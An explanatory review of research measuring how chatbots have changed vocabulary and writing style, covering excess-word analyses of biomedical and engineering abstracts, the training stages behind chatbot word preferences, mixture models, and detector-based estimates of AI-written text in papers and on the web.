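# Measuring how chatbots change human language and social norms

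## What a population-level shift is and how chatbots could cause one

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. OpenAI released the best-known chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation*. Linguists, computer scientists and psychologists soon began to ask whether so much contact with machine-written text was changing how people write, speak and treat one another. Much of their work is quantitative and compares large collections of scientific abstracts, web pages, news stories or podcast transcripts from the years before and after ChatGPT's release.

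A population-level shift is a change in a distribution across many people, such as the share of authors who use a certain word or the spread of sentence lengths from one writer to the next. A single abstract containing "delve" is weak evidence of a shift, because people used the word long before 2022. If the share of abstracts containing it rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the collection has changed, though no single abstract can show what happened. A distribution can also narrow while its average stays the same. For example, if half of a class writes very short sentences and half writes very long ones, and a year later everyone writes medium-length ones, the students' writing has become more alike even though the average length is unchanged.

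In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) help explain why the population is the right unit to study. They describe language as a codebook, a shared table of words and meanings that a community's members learn from one another and maintain together, and they say language models now help maintain it too.

Four things might shift, and they need different instruments.

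- **Vocabulary** is how often people use particular words. It is the easiest to count, and most of the research so far concerns it.
- **Writing style** covers how people build and arrange sentences, down to the punctuation. One example is epanorthosis, a figure of speech in which the writer puts up a phrase only to replace it with a stronger one. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines its overuse by language models.
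- **Conversational manners** are the ways people handle each other within an exchange: thanking, hedging, agreeing before they object.
- **Social behaviour** is what people do to and for one another, such as whether they apologise after a quarrel or whom they ask for advice. With it go social norms, the shared expectations about what others do and approve of, which no word count can reach directly.

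A shift in one of these is weak evidence for a shift in another. Someone can pick up "meticulous" without becoming any more polite.

### Direct use and internalisation

A biologist asks a chatbot to tidy an abstract and submits the result to a journal, including the word "delve". This is direct use, because the chatbot supplied the word. Some months later, the same biologist says "we should delve into that" to a colleague over lunch, without consulting a chatbot. If the biologist picked up the word from months of reading chatbot prose, this is internalisation. Hiromu Yakura of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin noticed something similar in himself about a year after the chatbot's release. He told Scientific American that "delve" had been gradually entering his vocabulary, and he and his colleagues went on to look for the same rise in other people's speech.

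The difference matters because if every chatbot went offline tomorrow, direct use would end at once, while internalised habits would persist and could pass to other people. Internalisation is also harder to establish, because its definition includes a claim about cause. We can't tell from the lunchtime remark whether the biologist got "delve" from a chatbot, a colleague or a novel.

Linguists used to be able to assume that a person had composed any text in an archive. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, argue that this assumption no longer holds, and call the problem human-authorship indeterminacy. A paragraph from 2024 may come from a person, a chatbot, or a person whose draft a chatbot reworked, and readers can't tell which from the text alone. Detectors, programs that estimate whether a model wrote or edited a text, make mistakes. When a word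 becomes more common in written documents, researchers therefore can't tell how much of the rise comes from direct chatbot use and how much from internalisation. Speech is better evidence of internalisation, though people sometimes read talks from scripts that a chatbot may have drafted. For this reason, Anderson and colleagues studied unscripted podcast conversation, and found a moderate rise in chatbot-associated words.

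### Why language models have favourite words

A model has a "preference" for a word when it produces the word more often than people do in the same place. For example, Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave a small OpenAI model the first halves of about 100,000 English news sentences to complete. The verb "emphasize" appeared near the start of 5,180 of the model's continuations, compared with 16 of the human originals.

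Developers train a chatbot in several stages, and a word habit could enter at any of them, even though the model learns from human text. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, which produces a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, it then trains on examples of good answers to requests. In preference learning, people compare alternative answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the chosen ones more probable.

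Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, tested possible explanations for ChatGPT's overuse of certain words. They started with 21 words that had spiked in biomedical abstracts and that ChatGPT-3.5 overused. These words were far rarer in news text, Wikipedia and human-written abstracts than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so the pretraining text was unlikely to be the cause. A corpus of national varieties of English gave no support to a popular theory that "delve" came from the English of the people who rate answers, perhaps Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward then compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2 that share an architecture, only one of which had gone through fine-tuning and human feedback. ChatGPT-written abstracts were much more predictable to that version than to the base version (a per-word entropy of 0.886 against 1.633, where lower means more predictable). The gap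 for human-written abstracts was smaller, 1.051 against 1.616. These results suggest that the later stages of training may cause the overuse.

An initial experiment to test whether human raters favor the suspect words was inconclusive. Participants in India showed no clear preference for abstracts containing them, and gave lower ratings to abstracts that opened with "delve", possibly because the word already had a reputation.

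A second attempt, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), went better. The researchers had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 half-abstracts written in 2020. The tuned version used "underscore" as a verb 124.9 times per million words, against 4.3 for the base version, and "nuanced" 51.4 times, against 0.6. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of those more often than the human authors had. They then built 30 pairs of abstracts, matched for content and length, in which one abstract had many of these words and the other had few. They recruited 400 raters, nine in ten of them from Africa because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. Of the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions, mostly for failed attention checks, 52.4% favored the abstract with more of these words.

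This is a slight taste, and its slightness may be why nobody had noticed it. Training can magnify it. In the standard mathematical treatment of preference learning, the model's probability of giving an answer after training is proportional to

(probability before training) × exp(*r*/*β*),

where *r* is the score the answer earns from raters' choices and *β* sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. A 52.4% win rate corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. With *β* at 0.1, a common setting, the word-heavy answer becomes about 2.6 times as likely relative to its rival as it was before.

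A factor of 2.6 is still much smaller than the eighty-fold jump in "nuanced". When the word-heavy abstract contained "nuanced", raters chose it only 46.6% of the time. So the experiment is good evidence that human ratings can produce word preferences, but much weaker evidence that they produced all the ones we see. Juzek and Ward attributed the difference between the two Llamas to human feedback partly because no other difference between them, including supervised fine-tuning, was known to cause overuse. They also acknowledged that the paired abstracts might have differed in sentence structure as well as vocabulary.

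Later work has confirmed that the habits take hold after pretraining, and has made supervised fine-tuning look more important. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, had base models and their tuned counterparts continue the same human-written openings, in five genres from news to fiction. One leading detector flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' continuations as machine-written, but only 9.2% of the base models'. So most of what makes chatbot prose recognisable comes from the later training stages combined.

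To tell those stages apart one needs a model saved after each of them, and a few open projects publish exactly that. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree". (Asked simply to pick a word, they said "serendipity" 46% of the time.) He then followed an open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, through its training, to see how often it gave the answer most common among the 105:

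| Stage of training | Share of answers matching the most common one |
|---|---|
| Base model | 23% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 54% |
| After preference learning | 58% |
| After final reinforcement learning | 57% |

"Serendipity" never appeared in the base model's answers, rose to 14% with supervised fine-tuning, and then declined. But the base models in the study already leaned the same way as the finished ones. Given about six leading candidates per category, they ranked the eventual favourite first in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a smaller OLMo model. The model's strongest biases tended to match what the pretrained version already favoured, while weaker ones were more often new and traceable to fine-tuning examples. Naming a tree is a different task from writing an abstract,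 so these results don't settle where "delve" came from, but they remove the reason for assuming that supervised fine-tuning played no part.

Ratings may still push in the same direction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that raters tend to favour answers a base model already considers likely, even when the answers are equally correct. If so, preference learning would strengthen tendencies the model acquired in pretraining.

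The most complete case history comes from OpenAI, which had access to its own training records. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of its GPT-5.1 model. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The company traced the habit to a reward signal, the score that reinforcement learning pushes a model to raise. The signal was designed to encourage the Nerdy style, but in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to answers given without that personality. Outputs mentioning goblins also turned up in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which had the habit even though it never launched with the Nerdy option.

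Developers' choices give their chatbots different writing habits. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found 0.49 em dashes per thousand words in a base Llama model and none in the tuned version, compared with 14.03 in a model from OpenAI. The base Llama figure comes from only four dashes, so the drop to zero means little, but the difference between the two companies' chatbots is large. A list of telltale words or punctuation marks describes particular models at a particular time.

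### Three routes of influence

Chatbots can change a population's language most directly by editing what people write. Yakura's team had ChatGPT revise millions of pages of emails, essays, papers and news with requests such as "polish" the text, and collected the words it kept adding, including "delve", "realm" and "meticulous". An author who accepts such a revision is using the chatbot directly, but may also learn some of its style by reading the revision closely, so editing can lead to internalisation too.

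The second route is conversation. Someone who consults a chatbot daily about work, health or a difficult relative reads a lot of its prose, including its habitual reassurance and hedging. Anderson and colleagues call the possible result a "seep-in" effect, in which repetition makes a word part of how someone talks even though they never chose it. They worry that social and political beliefs could spread the same way, though their word counts do not test this. Levin Brinkmann, one of Yakura's co-authors, points out in Scientific American that people copy selectively, favouring those they think knowledgeable or important. How much someone absorbs from a chatbot may therefore depend on how much authority they give it.

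The third route reaches people who never use a chatbot. A student who has never opened ChatGPT still reads abstracts that other people edited with it and listens to lecturers who have picked up its phrases. Juzek and Ward wrote in 2024 that models were arguably influencing the language of people who never use them. If non-users have been influenced in this way, the obvious way to measure the effect, comparing users with non-users, will underestimate it.

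Exposure can also lead people to avoid a word. Use of "delve" in biomedical abstracts fell from about 22 per million words in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that some writers had begun to avoid it as a mark of AI.

### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a word appeared 10 times per million words in 2018 and gained 2 every year, reaching 18 in 2022. At that pace it would have reached 22 in 2024, but it actually appeared 40 times per million that year. The figure of 22 is the counterfactual, an estimate of how often the word would have appeared without chatbots. The remaining 18 is the word's excess frequency, the part that the earlier trend doesn't explain. Attributing the whole increase since 2022 to chatbots would wrongly include the 4 per million expected from the earlier trend.

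The complication is a real one. Almost all of the 21 words that Juzek and Ward studied were gaining ground before ChatGPT existed.

Researchers can estimate a counterfactual by extending the old trend or by tracking similar words that chatbots do not favour. If those similar words grew by 20% between 2022 and 2024, the word in the example might have grown from 18 to 21.6 without chatbots, leaving an excess of 18.4. Juzek used this kind of comparison to study news writing in 34 languages. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, the words his test model overused became 15.1% more common on average, while matched baseline words became 4.5% less common.

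The two methods nearly agree in this example, but they can differ. Words sometimes catch on quickly for ordinary reasons, as "touch base" and "awesome" did in the 2000s. If the word in the example would have caught on in the same way and reached 30 by 2024 without chatbots, the true excess is 10, and neither method would have revealed it. Events can also change how often people use a word. "Align" became more common in the podcasts that Anderson and colleagues studied, but they note that people may have been talking more about aligning AI with human values.

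## Excess words in biomedical abstracts

During the Covid pandemic, researchers estimated the death toll by subtracting the deaths expected in normal times from the deaths that occurred. Dmitry Kobak of the University of Tübingen, who had worked on such estimates, later helped apply the same method to words. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) counted the words in 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Their method needs no samples of chatbot prose, unlike detectors and mixture models, whose users have to guess which chatbots scientists use and what they ask for.

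### From word counts to excess words

For each word, the researchers calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained it at least once. They first removed text that wasn't part of the abstract itself, such as "How to cite this article", because the words in a journal's newly adopted notice would otherwise appear as excess words.

They then projected each word's 2024 frequency from 2021 and 2022, leaving out 2023 because chatbots might already have affected it. If *p*₂₀₂₁ and *p*₂₀₂₂ are the word's frequencies in those years, its expected frequency in 2024 is

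*q* = *p*₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(*p*₂₀₂₂ − *p*₂₀₂₁, 0)

The formula adds one year's growth twice, once for 2023 and once for 2024. A word that rose from 2.0% of abstracts to 2.5% would have an expected frequency of 3.5%. For a word that fell from 2.5% to 2.0%, the formula ignores the decline and gives 2.0%, whereas extending the decline in a straight line would give 1.0%. Ignoring declines is cautious because a higher expected frequency makes the measured excess smaller.

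With *p* as the observed frequency in 2024, there are two measures of excess:

- frequency gap: *δ* = *p* − *q*
- frequency ratio: *r* = *p*/*q*

Kobak and colleagues use two examples to show why both the ratio and the gap are needed. A rare word whose frequency rises from 0.001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 10 but a gap of only 0.009. A common word whose frequency rises from 0.5 to 0.6 has a gap of 0.1 but a ratio of only 1.2.

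The rare word "delves" had a ratio of 28.0, meaning that it appeared in 28 times as many abstracts in 2024 as the trend predicted. Its gap was necessarily small because so few abstracts contained it. If it appeared in one abstract in a thousand, the gap would be just under 0.001. "Potential", a common word, had a gap of 0.052, or about five more abstracts in every hundred than the trend predicted. Its ratio was probably unremarkable. If its expected frequency were 0.20, for example, the ratio would be 1.26.

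### Comparison with the Covid years

Scientific vocabulary changes constantly, so the researchers ran the same calculation for every year from 2013 to 2023. "Ebola" had a ratio of 9.9 in 2015, and "zika" reached 40.4 in 2017, higher than "delves" in 2024. But no word had a gap above 0.01 in any year from 2013 to 2019. During the pandemic, ratios for words such as "coronavirus" and "lockdown" went above 1,000, and gaps reached 0.06, larger than the later gap for "potential".

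The year 2024 stands out for how many words jumped at once and what kind of words they were, rather than for the size of any single jump. The researchers counted a word as excess if its gap was above 0.01 or its ratio passed a cutoff that was higher for rarer words. By that definition, there were 190 excess words in 2021 and 454 in 2024. Counting forms of the same word, such as "delve", "delves" and "delving", as one word reduces the totals to 180 and 343.

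They also sorted all 900 excess words from 2013 to 2024 by hand into content words and style words, without seeing which year each came from. The excess words of the Covid years were almost all content words, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir" (an antiviral drug). Of the 454 excess words in 2024, 379 were style words, such as "notably" and "intricate". Two-thirds of these style words were verbs, whereas content words are mostly nouns.

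This is the paper's best evidence that chatbots were responsible. A new disease gives scientists new things to write about, but it probably wouldn't make them write "notably" more often in papers on unrelated subjects. A change in fashion could make a few such words more common, but nothing in the preceding decade suggests that it could do so for hundreds of words within two years.

### Why 13.5% is a lower bound

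Suppose the trend predicts that 20 of 100 abstracts will contain "potential", but 25 do. If chatbots explain the excess, they must have edited at least five of the abstracts. The true number could be much higher, because the excess doesn't include abstracts that a chatbot edited without adding "potential", or edited ones that would have contained the word anyway.

Combining words therefore gives a stronger bound than using a single word. For a group of words *G*, the gap is the share of abstracts containing at least one of them, *P*<sub>G</sub>, minus the share expected from earlier years, *Q*<sub>G</sub>. The researchers calculated this gap for two groups with no words in common. The first contained 291 rarer style words, each in fewer than 2% of abstracts, and had a gap of 13.6 percentage points. The second contained ten common words: "across", "additionally", "comprehensive", "crucial",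 "enhancing", "exhibited", "insights", "notably", "particularly" and "within". Its gap was 13.4 points. The paper's main estimate, the average of the two gaps, is that chatbots processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts, which would mean at least 200,000 papers a year.

For comparison, four Covid words ("covid", "pandemic", "coronavirus" and "sars") had a combined gap of 6.9 points in 2021. Almost any paper about Covid would use one of these words in its abstract, so that figure is close to the full share of papers about Covid, while 13.5% is a minimum for chatbot use.

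The lower bound has risen as more data came in. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) had put it at 10%, based on abstracts up to June 2024.

The 13.5% figure is a lower bound only if the projection is right. The researchers selected words because they had risen in 2024, and adjusted the list of ten by hand to make its gap as large as possible. They could therefore have included a word that rose for some other reason. One check is to look for excess in years before ChatGPT, when there should be none. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, did this for groups of words in Korean and found false gaps of at most 2.9 points. An error of that size in PubMed would account for less than a quarter of the 13.5%.

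Writers who pick up words from chatbots and then use them unaided are another possible source of error, because they add to the gap just as a chatbot's edits do. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate this influence from direct chatbot use, but they expect the influence to be much smaller and slower.

The bound also varied widely within PubMed. It was about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia, and 20% for those from China, South Korea and Taiwan. It was 7% for papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and 41% for computational papers from China. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in chatbot use, but native English speakers may use chatbots just as often and be better at noticing and deleting the odd words. The researchers therefore suspected that the true share across PubMed was closer to the highest bounds, above 30%.

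### Other fields and other words

If the method works, it should find something similar in a field with different subject matter and journals. Sanger and Maurer (2026), in *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, applied it to 149,452 abstracts from the American Society of Civil Engineers, covering 2000 to 2025. They used a longer baseline, fitting a straight line to each word's frequency from 2010 to 2022. The 32 largest gaps since 2005 between a word's actual frequency and its trend all occurred in 2024 and 2025. In 2025, "underscore" was about 2,600% above its trend. "Sustainable", which has a similar expected frequency and reflects a real research movement, was never more than 96% above its trend.

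They averaged the results from a group of rare words and a group of common words, as Kobak's team had done, and estimated that chatbots had influenced 15.3% of abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. The 2024 figure is close to the biomedical estimate, even though the best marker words differed. The six best common marker words for engineers in 2024 were "enhance", "employ", "address", "impact", "utilize" and "within".

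The 26.9% includes part of the rise since 2022 that would have happened without chatbots, so it isn't a lower bound in the way that 13.5% is. Sanger and Maurer found excess words by comparing each word with its projected trend, but they measured the groups by subtracting the share of abstracts that contained the words in 2022. They note that many of these words were already becoming more common.

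Andrew Gray, who works in the library of University College London, shows how much depends on the choice of words. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, searched Dimensions, a database of papers in all disciplines, for groups of words that other researchers had linked to chatbots. He left out words that authors seemed to have dropped once they became notorious. His baseline was generous to the innocent explanation. He found each group's fastest annual growth between 2017 and 2022, and assumed that it would have grown that fast in both 2023 and 2024. Whatever remained was surplus, shown here as a share of all 2024 papers:

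| Papers containing | Surplus, full text | Surplus, title and abstract |
|---|---|---|
| "potential", "significant" or "these" | 5.9% | 6.0% |
| "capabilities", "comprehensive", "effectively" or "enhance" | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| "additionally", "crucial" or "valuable" | 11.2% | 6.3% |
| "invaluable", "methodically", "noteworthy", "pivotal" or "strategically" | 7.0% | 1.1% |
| any two of the eight words from "additionally" to "strategically" | 12.2% | 1.4% |
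| "red", "blue" or "yellow" (control) | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The colour words are a control, since chatbots aren't known to overuse them. Their use barely changed, so the surpluses of the other words probably don't come from changes in how much text Dimensions makes searchable.

The same eight words give 12.2% in full texts and 1.4% in titles and abstracts. An abstract is usually less than a tenth of a paper's length, so it has little room for two fairly unusual words, even if a chatbot wrote all of it. Very common words also miss chatbot use, because a paper that already has the word is counted either way. "These" was already in almost 60% of papers in 2023. Each figure is a minimum, so the low ones don't contradict the high ones. Gray concluded that chatbots probably had a part in more than 10% of 2024 papers.

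### From a lower bound to an estimate

Two of Kobak's original team, with Lena Holzwarth as first author, have since tried to correct for the papers that a simple gap misses. In Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, the starting point is that the observed frequency of a word is a blend. Let *β* be the prevalence, meaning the share of papers that a chatbot wrote or edited, and *m* the word's frequency in those papers. Then

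*p* = (1 − *β*)*q* + *βm*, which gives *β* = (*p* − *q*)/(*m* − *q*)

Nobody can observe *m* directly, but it can't be more than 1, because a word can't appear in more than all of the papers. Setting *m* to 1 gives the smallest possible prevalence:

*β* ≥ (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*)

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. The simple gap is 17 percentage points, but the new formula gives 0.17/0.67, or 25%, because it also accounts for abstracts that went through a chatbot but would have contained "these" anyway.

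The researchers then enlarged the group of words until nearly every paper edited by a chatbot would contain at least one. At that point *m* is close to 1, so they treated the lower bound as an estimate of the prevalence itself. If the group is too large, nearly every human-written paper contains one of the words too, and the result becomes unstable. So they tried a range of groups, discarded results with large standard errors, and kept the highest of the rest.

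To check the method, they simulated 100,000 documents a year with a known share of chatbot text, and recovered that share to within two percentage points. But they supplied the correct human word frequencies, so this tested the algebra and not the projection of those frequencies from earlier years. The simulated chatbot also raised the frequency of every marker word in every document it touched, which a light edit of a real paper may not do.

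Kobak's team applied the excess-word method to 1,194,287 open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025, calculating expected word frequencies by fitting a straight line to 2018–2022. They estimated that 31% of 2024 abstracts showed signs of AI assistance, more than double the 13.5% from the earlier study, which used an overlapping but different collection of papers. For full papers, the estimate was 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, reaching 89% in December 2025. Kobak first thought the team had made a mistake, according to a Chinese news report by 王 (2026), *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*.

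A longer text gives a chatbot more chances to leave a marker word. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on random 255-word excerpts, about the length of an abstract. For December 2025 they estimated:

| Part of the paper | Whole part | 255-word excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
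| Full paper | 89% | 40% |

### What the 89% means

Holzwarth and colleagues write that 89% of papers "show excess of LLM-associated vocabulary". This is not a count of papers that contain suspicious words, which would be higher and mean very little. At least one of the 251 words they used to compare countries appears in 95% of papers from 2025, but also in 83% of papers from 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT.

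The estimate depends on how many papers have none of the marker words. The formula above equals 1 − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), where the fraction is the observed share of such papers divided by the expected share. An estimate of 89% means that these papers were about a ninth as common as the earlier trend predicted. The researchers infer that chatbots had written or edited some part of the other papers that were expected to have no marker words.

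The last row of the table suggests that a randomly chosen passage from a December 2025 paper had about a 40% chance of having gone through a chatbot, so much of the text in those papers may be untouched. No one can tell from word counts what the chatbot did. Gray told 王 that current methods can't distinguish a fully generated text from one where the author only wanted the grammar polished. The result also isn't evidence of whether the science is sound.

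Excess words don't identify which individual papers were written with a chatbot. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) estimates that a reviewer who took almost any marker word as evidence of chatbot use would have more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

### Vocabulary as a measure of prevalence

In 2026 Topaz and Bahl published a letter in *PNAS* titled *Lexical change is not a calibrated measure of LLM prevalence or its determinants*. According to Lee's summary, they argue that shifts in vocabulary can't support conclusions about who uses chatbots more, because nobody has calibrated the measure by checking it against cases where chatbot use is known.

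They criticized a study by Kyle Siler of the University of Toronto, who examined 7.3 million articles from four publishers and estimated that 57% of those from 2025 contained chatbot-associated language. Siler also compared regions, publishers and universities, and reported higher rates at lower-ranked institutions. His reply, *Interpreting a post-2022 lexical shift in academic prose*, appeared in the same issue. Later that summer he told 王 that research should look at how people use these tools as well as who uses them.

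The objection also applies to Holzwarth and colleagues, and it is most serious for comparisons between groups. They estimated a 2025 prevalence of 85% for South Korea and 28% for the United Kingdom, but the formula can give different estimates for two countries with identical chatbot use. Suppose that in both countries chatbots edit half of all papers, and 80% of papers would contain a marker word without any editing. If every edited paper in the first country contains a marker word, the observed share is 90% and the formula correctly gives 50%. If authors in the second country delete some marker words, so that only 90% of edited papers contain one, the observed share is 85% and the formula gives 25%.

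Some evidence suggests that the marker words track real chatbot use. *Lexical Diffusion*, a study of one ophthalmology journal, found that articles disclosing AI writing help had more chatbot-associated words in their discussion sections than articles that didn't. It found no detectable difference in ordinary academic words. This comparison is a useful check because it doesn't depend on a trend over time. However, it doesn't establish how much chatbot use a given frequency of marker words indicates, since authors who disclosed nothing may also have used a chatbot.

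Holzwarth and colleagues rely on surveys instead. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents said they used language models for writing assistance, which is close to the 77% estimate for that year's papers. The two figures are only loosely comparable because the survey counted people, whereas a paper usually has several authors, any of whom might use a chatbot. Survey results also vary with the respondents and the task in question, and those from around early 2024 ranged from 8% to 50%.

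No survey can check the expected frequency. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026), quoted in telescoper's *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (2026), notes that this frequency "stopped being observable in November 2022". Every estimate since then depends on a model of how often the words would have appeared without chatbots. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that their straight line becomes less reliable each year. If authors are adopting chatbot words by themselves, the line is too low and the estimate of chatbot use is too high. If they are avoiding those words, the line is too high and the estimate is too low.

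Small errors in the line can change the estimate a lot. The 251-word list gave an overall prevalence of 68% for 2025, which implies that about 84% of papers would have contained at least one of the words without chatbots. If that share were actually 88%, the estimated prevalence would fall to 58%.

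## How much text is written with AI: papers and web pages

Researchers need to know how much of a body of text people wrote before they can treat a change in the text as a change in people. For example, if em dashes became twice as common on the web, but a third of new pages came from chatbots that use them heavily, people might still be punctuating as they did in 2022. The share of text written by chatbots is also a rough measure of exposure, since readers can pick up a chatbot's phrases only if they come across them.

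Excess words give a minimum for the share of biomedical papers written with AI and, with stronger assumptions, an estimate of it. Researchers also measure prevalence by fitting a statistical model to a whole collection of texts, or by running a detector on each text and counting the ones it flags.

### The mixture model

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, studied 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. The papers came from arXiv and bioRxiv, two sites where researchers post work before journals publish it, and from 15 journals in the Nature portfolio. The researchers treated the sentences in each collection as a blend of human sentences and sentences that a chatbot had substantially rewritten. If *H*(*x*) is the probability of a sentence *x* in human writing, *M*(*x*) its probability in chatbot writing, and *α*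 the share of chatbot sentences, then its probability in the whole collection is

*D*(*x*) = (1 − *α*)*H*(*x*) + *αM*(*x*)

Holzwarth and colleagues' formula uses the same kind of blend, but Liang's team measured the chatbot frequencies directly. They had a language model reduce human paragraphs to outlines and then write new paragraphs from those outlines. This kept the subject matter roughly constant, so the differences were mostly in style. The human frequencies came from papers written in 2020.

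Suppose "crucial" appears in 10% of human sentences and 40% of chatbot sentences, and "insights" in 20% and 50%. These frequencies are invented and much higher than real ones. The model treats words as independent, so 10% × 20% = 2% of human sentences would contain both.

| Sentence contains | Human sentences | Chatbot sentences | Count in a collection of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words | 2% | 20% | 56 |
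| "Crucial" only | 8% | 20% | 104 |
| "Insights" only | 18% | 30% | 204 |
| Neither word | 72% | 30% | 636 |

If *α* is 0.2, the expected number of sentences with both words is 1,000 × (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20) = 56, which matches the observed count exactly, as do the expected counts in the other three rows. The observed counts would be about 470 times less probable if *α* were 0.1, and about 125 times less probable if it were 0.3. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of *α* that makes the observed counts most probable, here 0.2. It is found by maximising the sum of log *D*(*x*) over all the sentences. This method doesn't require classifying individual sentences, which the model couldn't do reliably because humans would have written 16 of even the 56 sentences with both words.

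Liang and colleagues used the full vocabulary instead of two words. To test the method, they mixed known shares of chatbot text, from 0 to 25%, into papers from 2022, and every estimate was within 3.5 percentage points of the true share. By September 2024, they estimated that chatbots had substantially modified 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts, 18.0% in electrical engineering, 8.9% in the Nature portfolio and 7.7% in mathematics. The same method gave between 2.4% and 3.4% for these four groups in November 2022, before chatbots could have had much effect, so a few points of each later figure are probably error.

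These estimates are shares of sentences, so 22.5% could mean that a chatbot rewrote about a fifth of every abstract, or all of about one abstract in five. Having a chatbot proofread the text raised the estimate by only about one point, so the method hardly detects light editing. These estimates can therefore be much lower than those of Holzwarth and colleagues, who count a paper if a chatbot left traces anywhere in it.

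These estimates can be wrong if the sample of chatbot writing doesn't match how authors use chatbots. Suppose "crucial" appears in 10% of human sentences and 16% of a collection's sentences. If it appears in 40% of the sampled chatbot sentences, the estimated AI share is (16 − 10)/(40 − 10), or 20%. But if authors ask for gentler rewrites, in which it appears in only 25% of sentences, the true share is (16 − 10)/(25 − 10), or 40%. Holzwarth and colleagues note that for computer science abstracts from early 2024, one mixture model gave 18% and another gave 35%, because the researchers had prompted different language models in different ways.

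### Newer figures for scientific papers

More recently, *MELD* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used an AI-text detector to score 5.7 million sections from 1.3 million arXiv papers. It flagged a section if its score was higher than 99% of those for sections of the same type and field from 2016 to 2022, so about 1% of those older sections would be flagged too. The flagged share was 4.1% in 2023 and 25.4% in January to July 2026.

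The detector also estimates how the chatbot was used. It labeled most flagged sections as polished or paraphrased, and fewer than 2% as written from scratch. A change in who publishes doesn't seem to explain the rise, because among 23,404 first authors with papers from both before and after the start of 2023, 77% had higher scores in the later period.

In some AI-related fields, the scores levelled off or fell in 2026. Li and colleagues suspect that newer models write differently, in which case the detector may be missing more of their text. A plateau in the scores is therefore poor evidence that authors have stopped adopting chatbots.

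Japanese grant documents show a similar rise. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) reports that a classifier flagged 19.2% of 12,101 project abstracts for fiscal year 2026, up from nearly zero for 2022.

*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports a much lower figure for medical articles than the 77% that Holzwarth and colleagues found for 2025. A detector flagged only 195 of 7,251 articles published since January 2022, or 2.7%. The period includes the months before ChatGPT, and the two studies covered different kinds of articles, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. Fifteen of the medical articles disclosed the use of a language model in writing, and the detector flagged only six of them. Fifteen is a very small sample, and some of the nine it missed may have had only a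 sentence or two corrected. Still, the result suggests that a detector looking for substantial AI text can miss much of the ordinary help that authors get.

### Half a million web pages

In August 2026, the Pew Research Center published a similar count for the web, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sampled 490,000 English-language pages, 10,000 at random from each of 49 snapshots of the web dating from January 2021 to July 2026. The snapshots came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies publicly accessible pages roughly once a month. A detector called Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and the researchers counted pages scoring at least 0.2 as AI-written or AI-edited.

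The detector flagged 10% of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot. Many of the other pages were older than ChatGPT, so the researchers also looked separately at pages dated after its release. The detector flagged 35% of those.

The 10% figure describes English pages online of any age, while the 35% describes recent additions. But only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and Pew Research Center cautions that these aren't a random subset. As a rough calculation, if the detector flags 35% of all recent pages and 1% of older ones, recent pages would have to make up about 26% of the snapshot to produce an overall figure of 10%. If they make up more than that, the undated recent pages must contain less AI text than the dated ones.

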